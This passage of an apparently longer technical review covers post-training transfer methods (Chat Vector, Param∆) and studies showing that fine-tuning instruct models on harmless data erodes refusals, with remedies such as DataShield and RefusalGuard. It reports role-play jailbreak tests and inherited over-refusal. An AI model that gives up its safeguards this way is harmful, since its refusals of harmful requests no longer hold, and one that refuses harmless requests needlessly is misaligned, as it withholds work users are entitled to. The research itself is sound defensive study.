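DPO was still in regular use in late 2026. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) describe SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical sequence, and they ran all three stages on 32 A100 GPUs, starting from Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a small model, describes one pass of offline DPO before reinforcement learning. Like SimPO, this version of DPO averages over tokens so that length doesn't bias the preference, but it keeps the reference model.

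But its first stage is distillation, in which the model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. A newer form, on-policy distillation, is the most visible alternative to preference pairs. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher provides target probabilities at every token. As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on fresh answers, but it gets much more detailed feedback than one score per answer. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites the report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose title lists reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as its post-training methods. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a method that combines several teachers. Neither cited title rules out an additional DPO stage.

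Some developers disclose too little to identify their training method. For example, Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a process similar to Gemma 3's with reasoning added, but names no training algorithm. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open reasoning models before Olmo 3 skipped preference training because developers saw it as a way to match human tastes rather than to improve abilities. Distillation would not remove the problem of inherited habits, since a student model that copies its teacher's probabilities is likely to copy its habits too.

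## Copying post-training by subtracting weights: Chat Vector and Param∆

When two models have the same architecture and descend from the same base model, a developer can copy post-training from one to the other using their weights. The developer subtracts the base model's weights from those of its instruct model, then adds the difference to the other model. Unlike distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's outputs, this method requires no training.

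### The arithmetic

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and post-training moved them to 0.53 and −0.24. The weight difference is +0.03 and −0.04. Another group has trained the same base model on Estonian text, giving weights of 0.58 and −0.19. Adding the difference to their model gives 0.61 and −0.23, which ought to produce a model that can handle Estonian and answer requests. A real model requires the same addition for each of its billions of weights, but no prompts, example answers or training steps.

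In general,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where each θ is the full list of a model's weights and λ sets the strength of the difference, usually 1.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector" for the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version. When the researchers added the task vectors of two image classifiers to their common starting model, the result kept on average 98.9% of the separate classifiers' accuracy. They also used task vectors as analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data, they took a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews, added the task vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. Their smallest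 model got 89.9% right, compared with 88.6% for the Amazon classifier and 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. Copying post-training uses the same kind of analogy, in which an English base model is to an English assistant as an Estonian base model is to an Estonian assistant.

Adding the Estonian difference (+0.08 and +0.01) to the instruct model gives the same result, 0.61 and −0.23. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) uses this method to add languages to an instruct model without labelled data in those languages. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, explain why the method appeals to speakers of small languages such as Basque, which makes up barely 0.03% of a major web collection. They need to train the base model on their language only once, and can then merge the trained model with each better instruct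 version of that base model.

### Chat Vector: a Chinese assistant without Chinese preferences

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Llama 2. They trained the 13-billion-parameter base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 chat model and the original base model.

For comparison, the team trained the same Chinese model with SFT on about 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 answers. They also combined the two methods, and tried starting from the chat model instead of the base model. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, with its own answers as the standard for a perfect score. GPT-3.5 judged safety on 1,400 prompts in seven categories, such as insults and crime, and on 1,000 role-play prompts meant to bypass the model's safeguards.

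| Training of Llama 2 13B | Answer quality | Unsafe answers | Unsafe under role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, then SFT | 6.13 | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Chinese text, then the chat difference | 7.03 | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| Chinese text, SFT, then the chat difference | 7.37 | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese text and SFT | 6.46 | 7.9% | 31.3% |

Adding the weight difference beat SFT on every measure, and combining the two gave the best answers. The SFT data probably contained few refusals, so SFT was a weak baseline for safety. Huang and colleagues could not compare their method with RLHF in Chinese because they had no access to Meta's RLHF data. Their method replaced only the post-training and still required training on Chinese text.

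In a separate test of toxicity, the models continued passages of web text translated into Chinese. A classifier flagged 8% of the Chinese base model's continuations as toxic, 4% after SFT and 1% after adding the difference. (The paper labels the figures 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 as percentages, but the average toxicity scores make sense only if they are fractions.)

The evidence on multi-turn dialogue is a single example, in which the user asked the model to remember "lightning bolt". The model with SFT and the chat difference recalled the phrase, but the one that had started from Llama 2 Chat did not. The Chinese SFT data contained only single exchanges, so this ability probably came from the chat difference.

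The method also preserved English ability. In a test with 7-billion-parameter models, the Chinese model scored 1.64 on the English questions after SFT and 7.04 after adding the difference, compared with 7.91 for Llama 2 Chat. A Korean model also scored higher with the difference (6.08) than with SFT (4.15). The method doesn't depend on RLHF, since a difference taken from a version of Tülu 2 trained with DPO scored 6.85 in Chinese, nearly as high as the difference from Llama 2 Chat.

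### Answers in the wrong language

Llama 2 Chat usually answers in English, and the weight difference transferred some of this tendency. The problem was worst in a second Chinese model, which another group had trained and released. The last column shows how often the models answered the safety prompts in Chinese.

| Added to the second Chinese model | Answer quality | Unsafe answers | Safety answers in Chinese |
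|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.58 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Chat difference | 7.07 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Half the chat difference | 4.61 | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| SFT and the chat difference | 7.86 | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| SFT and half the chat difference | 7.89 | 0.4% | 100% |

On this model, SFT gave better answers than adding the difference alone, so the first comparison doesn't show that adding the difference is generally better. Halving the difference made the model answer in Chinese again but lost much of the helpfulness and safety. Half the difference was enough only when the model had also been through SFT in Chinese.

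With the full difference and no SFT, the model answered 65% of the ordinary questions in Chinese, but only 21% of the safety prompts. Adding the difference seems to have copied both Llama 2's tendency to refuse and the English wording of its refusals. Sample answers from the first Chinese model fit this. When asked in Chinese how to obtain drugs, the version with only the difference declined in English and added that drugs are illegal and harmful. When asked to teach the user to swear, it replied with the Chinese for "No". The version that also had SFT refused both requests in Chinese, introduced itself as an AI assistant and explained its purpose.

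More recent projects also combine fine-tuning with adding a weight difference. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 48 billion tokens, including a large collection of Estonian, then ran SFT on 766,000 examples and DPO on English preference pairs, and finally added the difference between Meta's instruct model and its base. Adding the difference raised the score on an Estonian version of IFEval from 51.7 to 61.4, and the average over nine Estonian tests from 57.6 to 63.9. Meta's own instruct model averaged 51.0. So a model that has already had SFT and DPO can still gain from Meta's post-training. *ELO* (2026) adds the chat difference first and then runs SFT on only 31,000 examples. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the same subtraction to copy training in step-by-step reasoning.

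### Param∆: old post-training on a new base model

When a developer releases a new base model, its post-training normally has to start again. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested at Meta whether the old post-training could be reused. They took the difference between Llama 3's instruct and base models and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1. These are results for the 8-billion-parameter models:

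| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base with Llama 3 difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 32.3 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 27.4 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0 | 81.4 | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.3 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| API Bank (using tools) | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
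| Average of all 12 benchmarks | – | 58.9 | 59.9 | 66.3 |

The merged model followed instructions as well as Meta's official Llama 3.1 Instruct, but did much worse at competition mathematics and tool use. Its average score was 90% of the official model's, and the figure rose to 95% for the version with 70 billion parameters.

The merged model scored about the same as the old instruct model. At 8 billion parameters it averaged one point more than Llama 3 Instruct, and at 70 billion it averaged 75.9 against 76.2. Someone who only wanted a general assistant could have kept the old model and done about as well. The method is more useful when the new base model has an ability the old assistant lacks, such as knowledge of another language.

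The weak mathematics and tool use came mostly from the old post-training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, made the same swap independently and also tried the reverse, adding Llama 3.1's difference to the older base model. (This is a different Lin from the one behind URIAL.) Their MATH scores separate the two influences:

| 8-billion-parameter base model | No difference | Llama 3 difference | Llama 3.1 difference |
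|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

Changing the base model shifted scores by one to six points, while changing the post-training shifted them by 16 to 20. The copied weight difference carries over the skills of the post-training it came from, and a newer weight difference can improve an old base model.

Cao and colleagues also propose a formula for predicting a merged model's score, which adds the old post-training's gain to the new base model's score. For MATH at 8 billion parameters, this gives 11.3 + (27.6 − 10.4) = 28.5, very close to the actual 28.9. For IFEval it gives 58.5, well below the actual 72.3. Across more than 500 results at each size, the formula explains over 99% of the variation, but the scores range from about 1 to over 90, so even a rough prediction would fit well.

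To test whether a model keeps new knowledge after the addition, the researchers trained Llama 3.1's base model on an invented biography of a "Dr. Fantasy", then added Llama 3.1's own chat difference. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him, while the official instruct model got none right. It scored slightly higher than the official model on IFEval, but 11 points lower on a tool-use benchmark and nine points lower on HumanEval. A company could use the same procedure to turn a base model trained on its own documents into an assistant, though it would need to check for similar losses.

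### When addition should work

It is not obvious that two sets of weight changes should add up sensibly, since a neural network is far from linear. A short calculation shows what has to go right. Let a be the post-training difference, b the change from further training on, say, Estonian, and f any measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a good answer. For small changes,

$$f(\theta+a+b)-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\big[f(\theta+a)-f(\theta)\big]+\big[f(\theta+b)-f(\theta)\big]+a^{\top}Hb$$

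The first two terms are the separate effects of the two changes. The last term is the interference between them, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Halving both changes roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interference to a quarter, so addition is safest when the updates are small. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' finding that high learning rates during fine-tuning hurt merged models more than the individual models they came from.

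Interference also tends to be small when the two changes point in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different tasks are usually nearly at right angles, and suggest that this is why they can be added. Cao and colleagues found the same when they compared the weight changes from post-training in Llama 3 Instruct with those in a medical model and in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek. The changes in Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were much more alike, which they attribute to shared training data. Right angles don't guarantee that the last term is zero, because H can link changes to different weights.

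The third condition, shared starting weights, is a matter of degree. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then added the weight changes from fine-tuning one checkpoint to another checkpoint. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from general pretraining, and 4 and 5 from a later stage with more high-quality and scientific text. The figures are percentages of school mathematics problems solved.

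| Source of the difference | Added to checkpoint 3 | Added to checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 60.4 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 70.3 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 22.6 | 77.1 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 24.0 | 75.5 (ordinary fine-tuning) |

Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning checkpoint 4 improved checkpoint 5 slightly more than fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly, but adding the difference from checkpoint 1, an earlier version of the same model, ruined its performance. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that addition works best when every model on the straight line between the two models' weights also performs well. They also found that weak base models benefited much less. With the best difference from another checkpoint, checkpoint 3 still scored about 20 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

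Further training can recover the performance lost to a bad match. After fine-tuning on the same mathematics examples, the model that had fallen to 19.6% reached 78.6%, three points higher than checkpoint 5 reached with fine-tuning alone. The researchers therefore also recommend using a merged model as a starting point for training. Shadow-FT and GIFT, discussed below with refusals, use weight differences when fine-tuning instruct models.

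### Transfer between differently pretrained models

Two models pretrained separately don't store the same things in the same weights, even if they share an architecture. In the two-weight example, a second base model could work exactly like the first but have its two neurons swapped, so its weights are −0.20 and 0.50. Post-training would need to move them to −0.24 and 0.53. Adding +0.03 and −0.04 in the original order gives −0.17 and 0.46, so both weights move the wrong way.

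In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured the damage using two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Without transfer, the second model averaged 62.2% on eight classification tasks. Adding the first model's task vectors lowered this to 54.2%. A method called TransFusion, which matches up neurons that are in different positions in the two models, reached 63.7%.

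Son and colleagues' own method, BiCo, starts from how a weight difference forms. For a single layer, each training step changes the weights by the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The difference is the sum of these products, so a transfer has to translate both sides:

$$\hat{\tau}_B = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}$$

τ_A is the first model's difference for the layer, and the result is the version for the second model. To find the matrix R_in, BiCo runs the same examples through both models and looks for the rotation that best lines up the layer's inputs. R_out does the same for the error signals. Swapping neurons is one simple case of such a transformation. With five examples per class, BiCo reached 80.0%, ahead of two other recent methods, GradFix (70.8%) and THESEUS (68.9%). Fine-tuning the second model directly gave 92.9%, so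 BiCo recovered a little over half of the possible gain.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, record how fine-tuning changes a model's similarity scores between a set of images and a set of text prompts, then edit another model to reproduce those changes. The method does not match weights, and it works even between different architectures. When the recorded changes came from other models, the edited model improved 74–80% as much as it did with changes recorded on itself.

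These results don't show that chat behaviour can be transferred between unrelated language models. Park and Cho tested image-text and audio-text models. Son and colleagues included a text model, T5, but used it only for classification and trained a small classifier on top of it. Learning to refuse requests or keep track of a conversation is a much broader change than learning to recognise traffic signs.

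For language models, it is more practical to turn the difference into training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) compares the probabilities that an instruct model and its base model give to each possible next token v, and writes answers from the contrast. For a small weight difference Δθ,

$$\log P_{\text{instruct}}(v)-\log P_{\text{base}}(v)\;\approx\;\Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

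The right-hand side measures how far the weight difference pushes the model towards that token. The resulting text emphasises what post-training added. A developer can use it for SFT on a model of any size or architecture, but this requires training, which weight subtraction avoids.

### What comes with a copied difference

The "at zero cost" in Param∆'s subtitle applies only to the developer who copies the post-training. Meta had already paid for the demonstrations, preference labels and training runs behind the Llama differences. The method also requires both a finished instruct model and its matching base model. Because the difference comes directly from the source model's weights, a developer should assume that the source model's licence terms apply to the merged model, in addition to those of the model that receives the difference.

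Adding the weight difference also transfers the faults of the original post-training, such as the English refusals in Chinese conversations. Llama 2 Chat also tended to refuse safe prompts on XSTest, and the Chinese models may well have inherited this. Huang and colleagues' safety tests would not have revealed it, because they counted unsafe answers and not needless refusals.

Their results are nevertheless good evidence that adding the weight difference can transfer refusals of harmful requests, at least for Llama 2 in Chinese, though 23% of answers were still unsafe under role play. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also supports the idea that refusals can be transferred through weights. It copies selected weights from instruct models into their own base models, and traces refusals mainly to the feed-forward layers and the middle of the network.

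Param∆'s 12 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and instruction following, but not refusals. A merged model could reach 95% of the official model's average score and still refuse far too few harmful requests or far too many harmless ones. The Estonian and Iberian projects also tested instruction following but not refusals. *BYOL* (2026), which adds small languages to a general model by merging, describes the method as preserving safety behaviour without further alignment, citing earlier work. Because the second Chinese model lost so much safety at half strength, developers should test each merged model with both safe and unsafe prompts in its users' language.

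## What happens to refusals when an instruct model is fine-tuned

Most developers who reuse an existing model's post-training fine-tune an instruct model on examples of their own task, often with LoRA, rather than subtracting weights. They assume that the model will keep the behavior it learned in post-training, but it often stops refusing harmful requests, even when the fine-tuning examples are harmless.

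### Starting from a base model or an instruct model

An instruct model already ends its answers properly, keeps track of a conversation and declines some requests. It also comes with a chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's answers. A developer who starts from a base model has to teach all of this along with the task. For example, a company's 2,000 good answers to tax questions could teach a base model to answer such questions in a uniform style, but they probably contain no refusals and few second turns.

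Post-training also has drawbacks. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues) lists forgotten knowledge, wordiness and a weaker ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that instruct models depend on a narrow set of answer templates. When a constraint banned words needed for those templates, answer quality fell by 17% to 48% in instruct models from three families. In their base versions, the effect ranged from an 11% loss to a 7% gain.

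Instruct models can also be harder to train. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA training on the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 8B. The instruct model's loss was 22.6% higher than the base model's at the start and still 2.4% higher at the end. They also trained several instruct models on 2,000 general instruction examples and tested them on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Qwen3 4B's average score fell from 68.0 to 65.7, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 54.8 to 56.0. The examples were probably no better than those the models' developers had already used, so there was little to gain.

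An instruct model is still the sensible default for most tasks, because few developers have the data to teach conversation and refusals well. But developers need to check which existing behaviors their training weakens. When O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on narrow customer data, for example, its score for following explicit instructions fell by more than half.

### The 2023 warning

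In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first widely noted evidence that training on harmless data weakens refusals. They trained two instruct models for one pass on the public datasets Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

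| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The models still refused most of the requests. Refusals declined unevenly across subjects, and were consistently among the weaker ones for fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning. A developer who tests only a few obviously violent requests could therefore miss much of the decline.

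### Fine-tuning the same model five times

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council set out to study this problem, but found that they first had to ask how far they could trust the measurements. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 with LoRA on Dolly and a sample of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They did every run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets details such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data, which, together with a further experiment described below, gave 150 checkpoints.

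The team tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories, from insults and fraud to unqualified medical advice. A separate language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. The harmfulness score is the share of the 440 requests that the tested model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models on both datasets. Further passes through the data raised it more or left it at the higher level, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen no steady rise. The size of the increase varied between runs that should have been equivalent. In the most extreme case, Llama's score after four passes through Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores when it sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the spread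 was generally wider after fine-tuning. If a developer trains one model, tests it once and finds it five points safer than another, the difference may be due to chance.

Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they did use base models, some of the rise came from teaching the models to answer questions at all. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested URIAL, where a question-and-answer format made base models more helpful and less safe. Fraser and colleagues' finding about variation between runs holds either way, but the evidence that instruct models lose refusals has to come mainly from other studies.

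In a further experiment, the team kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained the Llama model on answers it had written. The harmfulness score rose far less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the damage came mainly from the datasets' original answers, not from LoRA or training itself.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness score went down. The service's log showed a safety evaluation, and they infer that OpenAI had added safeguards. GPT-3.5 Turbo had lost refusals after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer safeguards change the model or screen its answers.

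### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily write something harmful. For the hate speech requests, Fraser and colleagues also scored the answer to each fulfilled request with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. After training on Dolly, Mistral's average score rose, but only to around 0.3. Its scores also varied much more, and some answers were extremely toxic. Llama also fulfilled more requests after training, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little.

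When asked for insults to use against a relative at Easter dinner, Llama replied with a gloomy remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 for toxicity, while Mistral wrote a list of insults that scored 0.90. The judge counted both replies as fulfilling the request, so the two models would look equally unsafe here if measured by refusal rate.

Toxicity scores aren't enough on their own either, because a refusal and a harmful answer can have similar scores. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama model rebuked the user on one attempt (scoring 0.55) and wrote xenophobic abuse on another (0.65). A useful test needs both measures and several answers to each request. For other kinds of harm, such as fraud, it also needs to check whether the advice would work.

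### Training on school mathematics

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data has nothing to do with them. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model then complied with 34% to 39% of the requests in three collections of harmful prompts, up from about 7% in a related test before fine-tuning. Gemma 2 2B complied with 39% to 46% after the same training. Medical exam questions and general instructions had about the same effect on Llama as mathematics. Each figure is a single value without a margin of error, but a rise of around 30 points is much larger than the spread between seeds in Fraser and colleagues' experiment.

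The training may not even have improved the model's mathematics. Llama solved 81.0% of the problems afterwards, while Wu and colleagues measured 84.2% for the same instruct model without further training. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have prompted the model and scored its answers differently. Still, a developer should test the instruct model before fine-tuning it, since it may already be good enough.

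### Which harmless examples do most damage

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each training example by how far its answer is likely to push a model towards compliance. In Dolly, the highest-scoring examples had longer answers than the lowest-scoring ones and included many more open questions, general questions and brainstorming tasks. Classification, extracting facts from a passage and questions about a given text were more common among the lowest-scoring examples.

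Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with 13% of the requests in DirectHarm4, a set of harmful prompts. It complied with 37% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random Dolly examples, 91% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and 2% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples.

Some of the high-scoring "harmless" examples are not entirely harmless, such as one that explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. Others are plainly innocent, such as a long personal reflection on parenthood. The low-scoring examples may make a model look safer than it is, because they teach it to give very short answers, which provide little help with any request, harmful or not. DirectHarm4 alone cannot distinguish these short answers from better refusals.

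### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer, where Lin and colleagues had already found that base and instruct models differ most. Suppose an instruct model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 19 to 1. If fine-tuning makes the model 20 times as likely to start answering, relative to refusing, the odds become 19 to 20, and it refuses only 49% of the time. This could happen even if fine-tuning didn't change the probability of any later token given the words before it.

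Ordinary training data can easily have this effect, because nearly every example goes straight to an answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training changed token probabilities in responses to harmful prompts. High-scoring examples changed them most in the first tokens, while low-scoring ones changed them little anywhere. However, the start of an example doesn't always reveal the harm it does. Bi-Anchoring, a rival method that judges examples by only the first ten tokens of the answer, was worse at finding the damaging ones.

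The other explanation concerns the model's hidden states, the lists of several thousand numbers that represent a text at each layer. Researchers can average the hidden states for refusals and for compliant answers, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the space of hidden states. Research that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri build on links refusals to one such direction or a small group of them. Training on an unrelated task can disturb these directions because the task uses the same weights.

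Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. They used one direction in these states for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model complies. In the middle layers the two directions were almost at right angles, so a model can change along one without changing much along the other. Fine-tuning moved the hidden states for harmful requests far towards compliance but hardly changed them along the harmfulness direction, and they remained clearly separate from those for harmless requests. The model therefore still had the information it needed to refuse, but that information led to refusal less often.

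Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe more extensive damage, in which the refusal directions themselves shift and harmful requests activate them less. Their internal measurements seem to come from models trained on a few harmful examples, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on harmless data. The two explanations are compatible, since a hidden state that has moved towards compliance would make a compliant first token more likely.

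If training makes a model more compliant in general, it should also reduce over-refusal. A test like XSTest could check this, but these studies measured only responses to harmful requests.

### Mixing in safety examples

An obvious remedy is to add refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues added different numbers of safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture.

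| Safety examples added | Answers with the worst rating |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.5% |
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The first 250 examples removed over a third of the increase, and adding more made no clear difference. At best, the model was still more than three times as likely as the original to give one of the worst answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that imitating a few hundred refusals can't replace the RLHF that produced the original ones.

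They left the effect on usefulness for later work, but Bianchi and colleagues had found that too many examples from the same dataset made their own models overcautious. Developers can limit this overcaution by using Kim and Kim's explanations instead of stock apologies in the training data, and by including harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

### Keeping the original prompt template

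A developer can also keep the chat template and system prompt that the instruct model was built to use. The model learned to refuse with these in place during post-training, so it may not refuse in the same way if they change. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 paper titled *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning: The Crucial Role of Prompt Templates*, but they did not vary the template or system prompt themselves, and they list both among the factors that still need study.

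This remedy takes no extra data or computing. Its effect on over-refusal depends on what the system prompt asks for, and XSTest showed how much a protective prompt can increase needless refusals. Developers should also test the model with the same prompt before and after training, or they may mistake the prompt's effect for the training's.

### Filtering the data

DataShield filters out the examples most likely to increase compliance. It scores each example by comparing the hidden states of the dataset's answer with an estimate of the hidden states for the answer the original model would have given. The further the dataset's answer lies in the direction of compliance, the higher the score. Scoring needs 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and takes half an hour for 10,000 examples on one GPU.

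Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The table shows how many DirectHarm4 requests each model complied with.

| Model and training data | Before training | All examples | Highest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
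| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

It mattered which examples were removed, not just how many. When another method, GradSafe, removed a fifth of Alpaca, Llama 3.1 still complied with 58.3% of the requests. But filtering rarely returned a model to its original level of compliance, and models fine-tuned on filtered Dolly data still complied with about half of the requests or more.

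The study doesn't report how well the filtered models did their task. Any loss in performance probably depends on the task. A model that sorts invoices can do without brainstorming examples, but they are the main part of a writing assistant's training. Zhang and colleagues call this a critical challenge for tasks that need long answers. Removing examples that encourage compliance could also make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The study didn't test this either.

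### Restricting the update

If refusals depend on a few internal directions, training can avoid changing them. RefusalGuard finds these directions in the original model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|P(\tilde h - h)\big\|^2$$

Here h is a hidden state in the original model and h̃ is the same hidden state after training. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The full loss averages the penalty over tokens and sums it over layers. If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the first were the refusal direction, a change of (0.3, 0.4) would give a penalty of 0.3²λ = 0.09λ. The second number can change without penalty, so the model can use that direction to learn the task.

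These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The compliance figures give the range over the three collections of harmful prompts.

| Training data | Complies: LoRA | Complies: RefusalGuard | Task accuracy: LoRA | Task accuracy: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical exam questions | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

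RefusalGuard protects refusals better than any other remedy here, but loses about two points of accuracy. On the smaller Gemma model, it lost nearly four points in mathematics. It also differs from LoRA in that it leaves the weights unchanged and trains small modules that edit the hidden states. An ablation on Llama, apparently with harmful training data, isolates the effect of the penalty. Raising the penalty's strength, λ, from 0 to 0.1 cut compliance with harmful requests from 41% to 12% and lowered the task score from 78.1 to 77.2. At 0.5, compliance fell to 7% and the task score to 74.9.

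Preserving a model's original refusals should also preserve its tendency to refuse some harmless requests. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it isn't clear whether their method makes a model more cautious than it was.

### Training the base model and adding the update to the instruct model

Shadow-FT fine-tunes the matching base model instead of the instruct model, then adds the resulting weight changes to the instruct model. This gives the same weights as Chat Vector's method of adding the difference between the instruct and base weights to the tuned base model. Wu and colleagues think Shadow-FT works because the base and instruct weights are so similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sum of the absolute differences between them is 1.6% of the sum of the absolute weights in both models. Training takes no longer than usual, but the developer needs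 both versions of the model.

After training on the same 2,000 general examples, Qwen3 4B averaged 69.4 with Shadow-FT and 65.7 with direct training, compared with 68.0 before fine-tuning. Shadow-FT made little difference on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 56.2 with it and 56.0 with direct training. The method also works with DPO. After training on 1,000 pairs of mathematics answers, Llama 3.1 averaged 55.4 with the two combined and 54.6 with ordinary DPO.

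Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, use the instruct model to guide the training of the base model. The instruct model first reads each example answer, and the probability it gives to each token becomes that token's weight in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t q_t \,\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = p_{\text{instruct}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

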